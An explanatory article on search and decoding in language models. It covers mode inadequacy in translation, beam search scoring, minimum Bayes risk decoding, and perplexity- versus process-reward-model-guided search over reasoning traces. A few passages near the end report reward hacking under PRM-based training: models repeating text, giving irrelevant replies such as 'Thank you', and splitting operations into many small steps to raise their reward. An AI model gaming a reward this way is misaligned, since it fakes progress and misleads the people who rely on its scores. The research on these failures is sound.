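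Their account is compatible with that of Shi and colleagues, who explain why a small chance of stopping immediately (about one in 12,000 at a log-probability of −9.41) remains after training. A chance this small matters only when searching for the most probable output.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfectly trained generator can have a bad output as its most probable one. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as the share of bad examples is below one third. Now suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts and again ten bad outputs. The bad share must then be below 7.9 × 10^−30, because the probability of a good abstract is split among so many versions. If the bad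 share is small but above this limit, sampling from a generator that learned the data exactly would almost never produce a bad output, but exact search would always return one.

If this account is right, tasks with few correct outputs should not have this problem. Stahlberg and colleagues had trained the same type of network to translate and to correct grammar, a task where human editors agree much more closely than translators do. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell steeply. Grammar correction stopped improving at a width of about 10 but did not get worse, and beams wider than 10 always found the most probable output. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed it for more than 20% of sentences.

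The comparison counts against any explanation based only on the type of network. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a corrected sentence is usually about as long as the original, so Shi and colleagues would also expect few empty outputs. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, considers all the existing explanations incomplete. He argues that a generator must spread its probability widely to handle inputs that weren't in its training data, so its most probable output could be good, but we shouldn't expect it to be.

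### What a narrow beam rewards

If the most probable output is so often bad, beam search must owe its success to something other than finding it. Clara Meister, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell, in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, looked for a different score that beam search maximizes exactly. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token. For greedy search, the score is:

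log-probability − λ × sum over tokens of (surprisal of the chosen token − surprisal of the most probable token)²

When λ is 0, the best output is the most probable one. As λ grows without limit, the best output becomes the one that greedy search finds. Meister and her colleagues proved a similar result for wider beams, with a penalty on the whole set of partial outputs.

In the earlier ten-token example, the full translation takes the most probable token at every step, so it has no penalty. Stopping immediately has a surprisal of 2.12, compared with 0.22 for the best first word, so the empty translation's penalty is λ × 1.90², or about 3.6λ. Its log-probability is 0.11 higher than the full translation's, so any λ above about 0.03 ranks the full translation first. The scorer penalizes the same gap that Cohen and Beck limited when they barred large discrepancies.

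Meister and her colleagues relate this to the linguistic hypothesis that speakers spread information evenly over a sentence. Many people find "the family that you cook for" easier to understand than "the family you cook for", because the optional "that" signals the clause before its content arrives. In an empty translation, all the surprisal is concentrated in one token.

They tested penalties of this kind on 1,000 English–French sentences. Plain beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 and 14.7 at a width of 500. The best penalties raised the score at a width of 500 to 36.4. This shows that a scoring rule can include the preference that a narrow beam imposes by accident. The evidence that this preference is for evenness is weaker, because the penalties that measured evenness most directly worked least well. Those that also penalized high surprisal did better, so avoiding very unlikely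 tokens may matter more than spreading information evenly.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz favor a different remedy, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects the output that most resembles the generator's other outputs. The program draws S samples and compares each one, h, with all of them, using a similarity measure u:

score of h = [u(h, sample 1) + … + u(h, sample S)] ÷ S

Suppose nine of ten samples are translations with a similarity of 0.6 to one another, and the tenth is empty. Each translation scores (1 + 8 × 0.6 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.58, including its similarity of 1 to itself. The empty output is similar only to itself, so it scores 0.1 and would lose even if it were the most probable single output.

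Searching for the most probable output is a special case in which u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. This is a strange standard for translation because it gives a correct paraphrase the same score as an empty translation.

Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the similarity measure. These are their METEOR scores on the test sets.

| Direction | Single sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk |
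|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| German–English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| English–Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Nepali–English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| English–Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Sinhala–English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 |

The method did much better than single samples but beat beam search in only two of the six translation directions. Using METEOR both to choose and to grade the translations probably inflated its scores. More samples might have closed the gap in German, though the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples.

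### The most probable outputs of large language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to language models with seven billion parameters. They gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023 without training it to follow instructions, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other researchers had trained to do so. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. The lower rates for Alpaca and Guanaco make sense because their instruction training data always contained full responses.

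The larger models had other faults. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's most probable output was a placeholder for "no output". Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, much as the translation systems that Ott and colleagues studied copied their source sentences.

Non-empty outputs were often good. Most of LLaMA's answered factual questions with a single answer. Alpaca and Guanaco returned empty outputs mainly for open-ended requests. Search also returned empty outputs more often when the reference answer was long, even though the probability the models assigned to an empty output stayed level or fell. The probability of good answers fell faster, because longer answers allow more variation.

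Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length in a Chinese–English translation system to see what ranked below the empty output. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable four-token translation was "Four people died", at −9.22, and the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. Nearly all the outputs they found this way were fluent once the length was sufficient, but searching beyond 12 tokens took too much computation.

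There is little evidence on newer models. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) applied beam search to translation with large language models, but left exact search and beam widths such as 200 to later work because of the compute required. The results for Alpaca and Guanaco suggest that current models, which receive far more training on full responses, may give less probability to stopping immediately, though that wouldn't mean their most probable outputs are good.

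### From sentences to reasoning traces

The advantage of stopping early should be far larger for reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of tokens. Many of those tokens are easy to predict, but the table shows that this reduces the advantage only slightly.

| Average probability per token | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.012 | 10^−97 | 10^−969 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 5 × 10^−23 | 2 × 10^−223 |
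| 0.99 | 0.82 | 4 × 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−44 |

The averages are geometric means. Even with an average probability of 0.99 per token, a generator that stopped immediately once in 10,000 runs would give the empty output a higher probability than a trace of 1,000 tokens. Similarly, if the generator wrote a bare guess at the answer once in a million runs, that guess would be far more probable than a careful trace of 10,000 tokens. Exact search would then return truncated reasoning, even though almost every sample contained the full work. This is an inference from the arithmetic and from the results on shorter outputs, not an experimental finding.

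Some experiments with reasoning nearly address this question. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced a sampler that favors outputs with high probability under the generator. It aims to draw each output in proportion to that probability raised to a power, and a power of 4 worked best. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8% and its average response length from 600 to 679 tokens.

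So a moderate preference for probable traces does not necessarily shorten them. But the sampler built each response in 192-token blocks and mostly compared versions of equal length, so stopping early gave a response little advantage. It also made only a few changes per block, so it probably stayed far from the most probable output. Karan and Du caution that maximizing probability is not necessarily best for reasoning.

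Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, found that wider beams lowered accuracy or left it unchanged on mathematics and science questions. With the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply at widths above 2. Wider beams could produce this pattern by favoring shorter traces or by favoring other traces that are probable but wrong. The researchers counted the tokens each search generated but did not report the length of the traces it returned, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

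Mathematics problems also differ from translation in having one correct answer that many traces can reach. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) therefore distinguishes the probability of a trace from the probability of an answer, which is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that lead to it. In the unit puzzle from earlier, a generator might reach 40 in 70% of its samples, through traces that each have a probability below one in a million. A bare guess of 14.4 with a probability of one in 10,000 would still be the most probable single output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids choosing this guess if it counts two traces as similar whenever their final answers agree. It is then the same as majority voting and returns 40.

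## Beam search guided by the model's own confidence

The generator's own confidence takes the least compute of any score for guiding a search over reasoning steps. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared this score with a process reward model and found that confidence gave no benefit at any beam width they tried.

They measured confidence by perplexity. For a text of m tokens with total log-probability s:

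perplexity = exp(−s / m)

A perplexity of 1.25 means the tokens had an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.8. Lower perplexity means higher confidence. Picking the lowest perplexity is the same as picking the highest log-probability per token, so this scorer already normalises for length.

### Two scorers on the same questions

The test set was MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The generators were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At a beam width of k, the search kept k traces and sampled k next steps for each, so it chose from k² candidates. A width of 1 is ordinary single sampling. Dalal and colleagues stopped at a width of 4 because one run on one subject already took about a week on a GPU.

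The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over subjects.

| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

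When perplexity guided the search, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9 at a beam width of 4, while Qwen stayed level. All three models gained when a process reward model (PRM) guided the search instead, with Mistral gaining 8.9 points.

The losses are uncertain. If we treat the runs as independent, Llama's loss is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.2, compared with about 2 for each of the gains. The standard errors include differences between subjects, which affect all widths, so a subject-by-subject comparison might give a clearer answer. The difference between the scorers is more certain. At a width of 4, the PRM beat perplexity by 11.1 points for Llama and 12.7 for Mistral.

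### Why the best of many scores is inflated

Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise, with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate. A pool of n candidates contains one correct candidate, whose true quality is higher by Δ than that of the n − 1 wrong ones.

The chance that a noise term exceeds t standard deviations is very roughly exp(−t²/2). Among n − 1 wrong candidates, we therefore expect about (n − 1) × exp(−t²/2) to exceed that mark, and this number falls to one when t = √(2 log(n − 1)), with log the natural logarithm. The best score among the wrong candidates is therefore too high by about:

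bias ≈ σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

The correct candidate is a single draw, so its score is right on average. Dalal and colleagues conclude that search helps only while Δ is larger than the bias. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

largest useful pool = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

With a signal-to-noise ratio Δ/σ of 1, the largest useful pool is 1 + e^0.5, or about 2.6 candidates. A beam width of 2 needs 4 candidates, so the largest useful width is 1. With a ratio of 2.33, the largest useful pool is about 16 candidates and the largest useful width is 4. Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a slightly better scorer can make a much wider search useful.

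The short formula overstates the bias in small pools. For 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, but the expected maximum of 15 normal draws is 1.74σ. Dalal and colleagues also give a formula that comes close to the true value, but they derived the pool size from the short one.

They did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They inferred the largest useful width from the accuracy results, as 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, so those results illustrate the formula but do not test it.

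### Inflated scores and worse choices

An inflated top score does not by itself make the selection worse. If Δ is zero, the scores are pure noise and every candidate is equally likely to come first, so the search amounts to a random draw from the pool, as single sampling does. Raising the quality of the correct candidate can only increase its chance of coming first. With equal noise and a positive Δ, choosing the top-scoring candidate therefore gives the correct one at least as often as single sampling does.

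The next table shows how often the top score belongs to the one correct candidate, calculated from the assumptions above.

| Pool | Beam width | Random draw | Top score, Δ/σ = 1 | Top score, Δ/σ = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 55% | 88% |
| 9 | 3 | 11% | 36% | 78% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 26% | 70% |

At a ratio of 1, all three pools are larger than the supposed limit of 2.6, yet selection beats a random draw in each.

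The percentages fall as the pool grows only because, in the model, each pool has one correct candidate, whatever its size. If each candidate instead has a one in four chance of being correct, then with a ratio of 1 the top-scoring candidate is correct 45% of the time in a pool of 4 and 64% of the time in a pool of 16. More candidates always help under these assumptions, because a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is correct.

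Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is too cautious when there are several correct candidates, and that widening the search beyond it may still help. But they also write that widening the search beyond the limit degrades performance, a claim that does not follow from their assumptions.

Purely random scores would leave accuracy flat, as it was for Qwen. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, they must have another cause, possibly scores that are noisier for wrong candidates than for correct ones. Suppose correct candidates score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 3. In a pool with one of each, the correct candidate scores higher 62% of the time. With eight of each, the best correct score averages about 2.4 and the best wrong score about 4.3, so a wrong candidate usually scores highest. Such a scorer helps in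 a small search but does harm in a larger one, which is a case of over-optimisation.

Δ may also be negative on some problems, in which case the scorer systematically gives worse steps higher scores. The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes GRACE, a search method designed to counter the high probabilities that language models often assign to incorrect reasoning steps.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured more directly how well a response's probability predicted whether it was correct, using 32 responses to each prompt. On five of six benchmarks, the correlation averaged about zero, with roughly as many negative values as positive ones. On the sixth, MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it was positive on average. Karan and Du reported higher accuracy on programming and science questions too, but gave response lengths only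 for MATH-500, so the slight lengthening they found there may not carry over to other tasks.

The correlation also tended to be higher for prompts that a model answered correctly more often. Searching for probable responses may therefore help most when the generator is already reliable and hurt when it is not. This would fit the order of Dalal and colleagues' results, in which the most accurate generator lost nothing, but three generators are too few to establish a pattern.

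Across different prompts, higher probability was usually associated with correct answers. Probability can therefore help identify which questions a model can answer, even if it doesn't help choose among the model's answers to one question. When Zenn and Geiping weighted majority votes by probability, accuracy often fell below that of a plain vote.

Dalal and colleagues also examined individual selections in the search with Mistral on high-school biology, where perplexity-guided search lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 59.7%. In one case, the search ranked a trace leading toward the wrong answer above one leading toward the right answer by 0.009. The top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. These near-ties explain why the search gained little, but they don't explain the drop in accuracy, because choosing randomly between such candidates would not cause one.

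They then looked at 25 questions that single sampling had answered correctly and the beam of 4 had not. The wrong traces consistently had better scores than the correct ones. This is weak evidence that perplexity favours errors, because a search that maximises a score will usually return a higher-scoring trace whether or not its answer is correct. A fair test would also include the questions that only the beam of 4 answered correctly.

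### Predictable and repetitive text

Averaging log-probability per token removes the advantage of stopping early, since an extra token lowers the average only if it is less predictable than the earlier tokens were on average. But more predictable tokens raise the average even if they contribute nothing to the solution.

Suppose a generator writes 100 tokens with an average probability of 0.8 and then repeats itself for 900 tokens at 0.99 each.

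| | First 100 tokens | All 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −22.3 | −31.4 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Perplexity | 1.25 | 1.03 |

A search by total log-probability would prefer the shorter text, while one by perplexity would prefer the version with 900 useless tokens.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found this preference in 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the generators Dalal and colleagues used. Longer responses to mathematics questions tended to have lower perplexity. Perplexity did not clearly separate correct from incorrect responses, and it favoured responses that contained no answer. Such responses often came from repetition, early stopping or very long reasoning that ignored the required format.

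Kang and colleagues proposed a different confidence measure, self-certainty, which uses the generator's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of only the chosen one. It measures how far those probabilities are from being equal. The score was largely independent of length, and it kept improving selection up to 64 candidates, while other confidence measures levelled off or got worse after 16. But removing the length bias did not make confidence a good indicator of correctness. On the MATH benchmark, self-certainty reached 56.7% with 64 candidates, compared with 63.4% for majority voting.

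In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found more repetition when they applied Karan and Du's sampler to harder problems. On MATH-500, the sampler raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling for three generators. On AIME, which is harder, it brought no consistent gain. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The sampler can favor predictable text even without averaging, because it mostly compares versions of equal length.

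Dalal and colleagues' scorer may also have favoured long steps because it computed perplexity over the prompt as well as the reasoning. A prompt is usually harder for a generator to predict than its own text, so extra reasoning raises the average log-probability. Suppose a prompt of 200 tokens averages −2.0 per token and the reasoning that follows averages −0.3. The overall average is −1.66 with 50 tokens of reasoning and −1.27 with 150. The longer candidate therefore scores better, even though the reasoning in both is equally predictable.

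This is only an inference from the arithmetic, because Dalal and colleagues do not report trace lengths. Unfinished candidates in the same round have the same number of steps, so any length bias would have to come from longer steps or from when a trace finishes. The paper's accuracy figures are consistent with padded reasoning, reasoning cut short, or wrong steps of ordinary length.

### A proof in favour of beam search

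In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about searching by the generator's probabilities. They study a program that can sample tokens but can't read their probabilities. For each partial output, it draws N next tokens and estimates their probabilities from how often each one appears. It ranks the extended outputs by total estimated log-probability and keeps the best b. It then chooses among the finished outputs using scores from a reward model.

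Plain beam search can provably discard the correct output at least half the time. In one constructed case, this happens whenever the beam width is between 2 and N/2 and N is at most C²/16, where N is the number of samples per partial output and C is 1 divided by the probability of the correct next token. If that probability is 1/50, C is 50 and the result covers up to 156 samples per partial output.

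The correct first token appears about three times in 156 draws. The remaining probability is spread so thinly over wrong tokens that each one drawn appears only once. Each of these tokens gets an estimated probability of 1/156, far above its true probability. After a wrong first token, only two second tokens are possible, each with a probability of 1/2. A wrong pair therefore gets an estimated probability of about 1/312, while the correct pair's true probability is 1/2,500, so wrong pairs fill the beam and push out the correct one.

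Here, noise causes a real loss because it affects tokens unequally. A very rare token enters the ranking only if the program draws it, and its estimated probability is then far too high. A beam width of 1 would keep the correct first token about 82% of the time, since only that token is likely to appear twice. As in translation, a narrow beam avoids some of the unlikely openings that a wider one would keep. But the construction is artificial because it needs a vocabulary much larger than C⁴ (more than six million tokens when C is 50).

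He and colleagues address this by dropping tokens with low estimated probabilities before ranking. The number of samples needed per partial output then grows nearly in proportion to C instead of C², if output length and the other conditions stay fixed. The threshold in their proof depends on the probability of the correct token, which a user does not know, so their practical version drops every token that appears less than 0.3 times as often as the most frequent one. This resembles the limit that Cohen and Beck placed on large discrepancies in translation, and it has a similar drawback, because a correct but unusual step can fall below the threshold.

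They also prove an advantage over best-of-n on long problems. If each token is correct with a probability of 0.8, an output of 10 tokens is entirely correct about once in 9 samples, and one of 40 tokens about once in 7,500. The number of samples best-of-n needs therefore grows exponentially with length. Filtered beam search can discard a wrong start without finishing it, so the number it needs depends on the hardest single token and grows only as a power of the length, roughly the cube. In simulations with up to 40 tokens, best-of-n and majority voting lost accuracy quickly as outputs grew longer, while beam search lost much less.

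This advantage affects only whether the search keeps the correct output. The bound on the final reward model's errors still generally grows exponentially with length, and more sampling does not reduce it.

The proof also requires that, at every length, the correct partial output have a higher log-probability per token than any other of the same length, by at least a fixed margin κ. This includes outputs that differ only in their last token, so the correct token must be the generator's most probable next token at every position. Greedy decoding with exact probabilities would then always return the correct output, and the only remaining difficulty is estimating those probabilities from samples.

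The required margin also grows with position. At position t, the correct token's log-probability must exceed every alternative's by at least t × κ. With κ = 0.01, the correct token at position 1,000 must be at least about 22,000 times as probable as the next best one.

He and colleagues show that a condition of this kind is necessary. Without it, in some cases a beam of width 1 loses the correct output at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. Zenn and Geiping's near-zero correlations suggest that many real prompts do not meet the condition.

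In a test with a real generator, Qwen3-1.7B-Base multiplied 4 × 4 matrices of whole numbers. With similar sampling budgets and a beam width of 2, filtered beam search solved 38.8% of 500 problems, compared with 37.2% for plain beam search and 33.2% for best-of-n. Filtered beam search solved eight more problems than plain beam search, which could be due to chance. Widening the beam made a much larger difference than adding the filter.

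| Beam width | Plain beam search | Best filter setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| 8 | 53.6% | 55.0% |

He and colleagues chose the best filter setting on the same problems, which makes the results in the last column look better than they should, and the wider beams generally used more samples. Even so, the gains from width contrast sharply with the perplexity results for Llama and Mistral. The task may explain part of the difference, since each digit in a matrix product has one correct value. The reward model may explain another part, because it chose the final output and a wider beam gave it more finished candidates, whereas Dalal and colleagues relied on perplexity throughout.

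The theory does not cover changes in length because He and colleagues fix every output at the same number of tokens. No candidate can be selected for stopping early or for adding predictable text to raise its average.

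## Repetitive steps and two-step solutions under a process reward model

When Snell and colleagues searched over reasoning steps with a process reward model (PRM), some solutions ended in repetitive steps and others had only one or two steps. Wide beams similarly shortened translations, and averaging log-probability can also favor predictable filler.

The experiments used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, to generate solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. Compute was counted in generations, each roughly one full solution, with up to 256 allowed per problem. For beam search, the budget is the number of candidates in each round. With 256 candidates, the search kept either 64 or 16 partial solutions, depending on the setting.

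At small budgets, beam search was more accurate than best-of-n with weighted votes. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. A third method, lookahead search, had the generator write up to three further steps before the PRM scored a candidate. It generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues think the PRM's errors are the likely reason extra search stopped helping.

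### Repeating a finished answer

One of the solutions they printed answers the unit puzzle from earlier, this time with the PRM's real scores.

| Content of the step | Score |
|---|---|
| One dap is 7/4 yaps | 0.21 |
| One yap is 3/5 baps | 0.32 |
| A remark that these values can be plugged in | 0.31 |
| 42 baps are 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| 70 yaps are 40 daps | 0.87 |
| The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| "And we're done!" | 0.91 |
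| "And that is our final answer." | 0.90 |

The solution then restates the result and repeats both closing lines, still scoring 0.90 to 0.91. The score drops to 0.64 only at the empty steps that follow.

The PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so even a perfectly accurate one would give the filler a high score once the solution has reached 40.

The search therefore does little to favor finishing over continuing. In another printed example, the generator reached the correct answer, 1600, and restated it several times. The last restatement scored 0.94, and the line that submitted the answer scored 0.91. If the search had compared two such lines in the same round, it would have kept the restatement.

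The PRM's training data may have made this worse. Snell and colleagues removed samples without a readable final answer, so the PRM was never trained on solutions that ran on without giving one.

Both of these padded solutions are correct, so the padding only wasted tokens. Padding could reduce accuracy if a solution reached the 40-round limit before its final answer, but neither example did.

### Answering too soon

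Snell and colleagues also report that too much search can produce overly short solutions of one or two steps. The scoring rule allows this because it scores a solution by its last step alone, so missing work does not directly lower the score.

Comparing candidates at different stages may also favor short solutions. The correct first step in the table scored only 0.21, presumably because the generator often went wrong in later steps. A candidate that skips the work and guesses an answer in its first line would rank above that step if the PRM scored the guess higher than 0.21.

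A larger budget makes such a candidate more likely to appear. If one first step in 100 is a bare guess, a pool of 4 contains at least one guess 4% of the time, and a pool of 256 does 92% of the time. To be selected, the guess must still win the final weighted vote, which requires a high score or many copies.

### How often solutions change length

Snell and colleagues give examples of both distortions but do not report how often either occurred. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) counted the steps in solutions to 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and a PRM from the same family.

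| Method | Mean steps | Reached an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 9.7 | 98.2% | 72.7% |
| Beam search, current score | 9.2 | 98.7% | 71.8% |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 9.4 | 96.5% | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 8.8 | 97.8% | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 5.3 | 52.7% | 46.0% |

The figure of 9.7 steps is the same for every method of choosing among the eight samples, so it is probably the average of all of them and therefore a suitable baseline of unselected solutions. Beam search shortened solutions by about 3% to 5% and did not change accuracy significantly. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the whole tree, produced much shorter solutions, but nearly half of them never reached an answer.

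An average step count can hide both repetitive solutions and very short ones. If a search cut one solution in 20 from ten steps to two and padded another from ten to 18, the average would stay at ten. The beam searches also chose from only 24 candidates per round, about a tenth of Snell and colleagues' largest budget. The step counts make a large change in the average unlikely with 24 candidates, but they do not rule out occasional extreme cases.

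Researchers have measured stronger distortions when using PRM scores as training rewards, where the generator can adapt to the scorer. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that word sequences were repeated more often as the reward rose and accuracy fell. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or no reply at all, and the PRM rewarded both highly.

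The way a program combines step scores can itself create an incentive to write more steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many small steps when part of the reward was the share of correct steps. With one wrong step, a five-step solution has a share of 80%, while a 20-step solution has 95%. Snell and colleagues avoided this particular incentive by using only the last step's score.

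The direction of the change can also depend on the beam width. *From r to Q* (2024) tested beam search on a model trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries. Two beams gave shorter summaries that a GPT-4 judge preferred more often, while five or seven gave much longer and worse ones. An average over several widths could therefore hide a large effect.

### Losses on easy problems, gains on harder ones

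Snell and colleagues sorted the 500 problems into five groups of about 100 by how often PaLM 2-S* solved each problem in 2,048 samples. They then compared beam search with best-of-n at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

In the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently outperformed best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group. Over all problems, the methods nearly tied at large budgets, which hid beam search's losses on easy problems and its gains on harder ones.

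Each group is small. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for 100 problems is 4 points, so a small decline in a single group could be due to chance. The pattern is more convincing because it was broadly similar with two other models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-M. It also appeared when the researchers sorted the problems by the PRM's average score, without using the correct answers.

A program could therefore choose its search method based on how hard the problem is. Snell and colleagues found that this nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute. They did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, far more than the search itself.

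### Do the PRM's errors explain the losses?

Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM's scores are mostly correct on easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the PRM has learned to reward. On harder problems, the generator rarely finds the correct answer by itself, and the benefit of the PRM's guidance outweighs the harm from its errors.

If accuracy truly declines, errors in the PRM's scores must be part of the cause. If the PRM gave each step's exact chance of success, the highest-scoring of several sampled steps would have, on average, at least as high a chance as a random one, so keeping it could not lower expected accuracy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search misses the best output even with an exact value function, but those cases need outputs with rewards of different sizes, whereas a mathematics answer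 is either right or wrong.

It is less clear that the errors responsible come from irrelevant features the PRM has learned. The 2024 version of the paper cited the poor results of lookahead search, its most powerful method, as a sign of over-optimisation. But looking three steps ahead takes four times as much computation per candidate, so lookahead search could consider only a quarter as many candidates with the same compute budget. The version published in 2025 explains the poor results only by this extra computation and calls exploitation of the PRM on easy problems "possible".

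Best-of-n can also over-optimize a learned scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one large reward model's scores for responses to instructions as the true scores, and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. When they chose responses by a smaller model's score, the true score first rose with n and then fell. It followed the formula d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n) and α and β depend on the smaller model. They chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. Gao and colleagues also showed that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain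 the decline if true scores are normally distributed too. Dalal and colleagues describe best-of-n as beam search with a depth of one. Beam search repeats the selection at every step, which may be why it lost accuracy at budgets where Snell and colleagues' best-of-n did not.

Beam search can also do more harm on easy problems, because majority voting among independent samples already works well there. If each sample is correct with probability 0.8, a majority of five is correct 94% of the time, and a majority of 64 almost always. Beam search can lose this advantage because its final candidates often share an opening, and an error there affects all of them. On a hard problem where most samples are wrong, a vote among independent samples usually fails anyway, so little is lost by using beam search.

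A direct test would compare the PRM's score for each selected step with the generator's measured success rate from that step. If the scores exceeded the success rates by more as the budget grew, including on easy problems, Snell and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger. They already had a method for measuring success rates, because they used it to train the PRM.

### One step takes over the tree

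Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush repeated the comparison with openly available models in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024). Their main generator was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model from Meta. Beam search matched best-of-16 with a budget of 4 and best-of-256 with a budget of 16, making it 4 and 16 times as efficient, respectively.

Difficulty had a similar effect to the one Snell and colleagues found. Beam search helped on medium and hard problems but tended to do worse than best-of-n on easy ones, especially at large budgets. Even majority voting, which uses no verifier, sometimes beat beam search on easy problems. Across all problems combined, however, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-n, unlike in Snell and colleagues' experiment.

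In the search trees, the researchers found that all the surviving candidates could descend from a single highly scored step. Suppose the search has 256 candidates per round, keeps 64 and samples four continuations of each. If every descendant of one first step outranks all the other candidates, that step has four surviving descendants after the second selection, 16 after the third and 64 after the fourth. All 256 final candidates then share the same first step.

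Diverse verifier tree search limits the effect of an overrated step by dividing the budget into independent subtrees. With 256 candidates and four continuations per step, there are 64 subtrees. In each one, the program keeps only the highest-scoring of four steps, samples four continuations from it, and repeats. An overrated step can take over its own subtree but cannot displace candidates in the other 63.

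This method did better than beam search at large budgets, mainly on easy and medium problems, while beam search remained better at small budgets. The result fits both the idea that shared openings cause the losses and Snell and colleagues' explanation, since picking the best of four candidates gives the reward model's errors less influence than ranking 256 together. Hugging Face's researchers did not report solution lengths, so we don't know whether separate subtrees also reduce padding or very short solutions.

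In these experiments, Llama's default chat template also caused strange steps by removing the line breaks that marked the end of each step. Odd steps in a searched solution can therefore come from a formatting error rather than from the scorer.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) kept a single tree but penalized similarity among the surviving partial solutions. They reason that a PRM tends to make similar errors on similar solutions, so a varied set is less exposed to any one error. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64.

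| Generator | Best-of-n | PRM beam search | With similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
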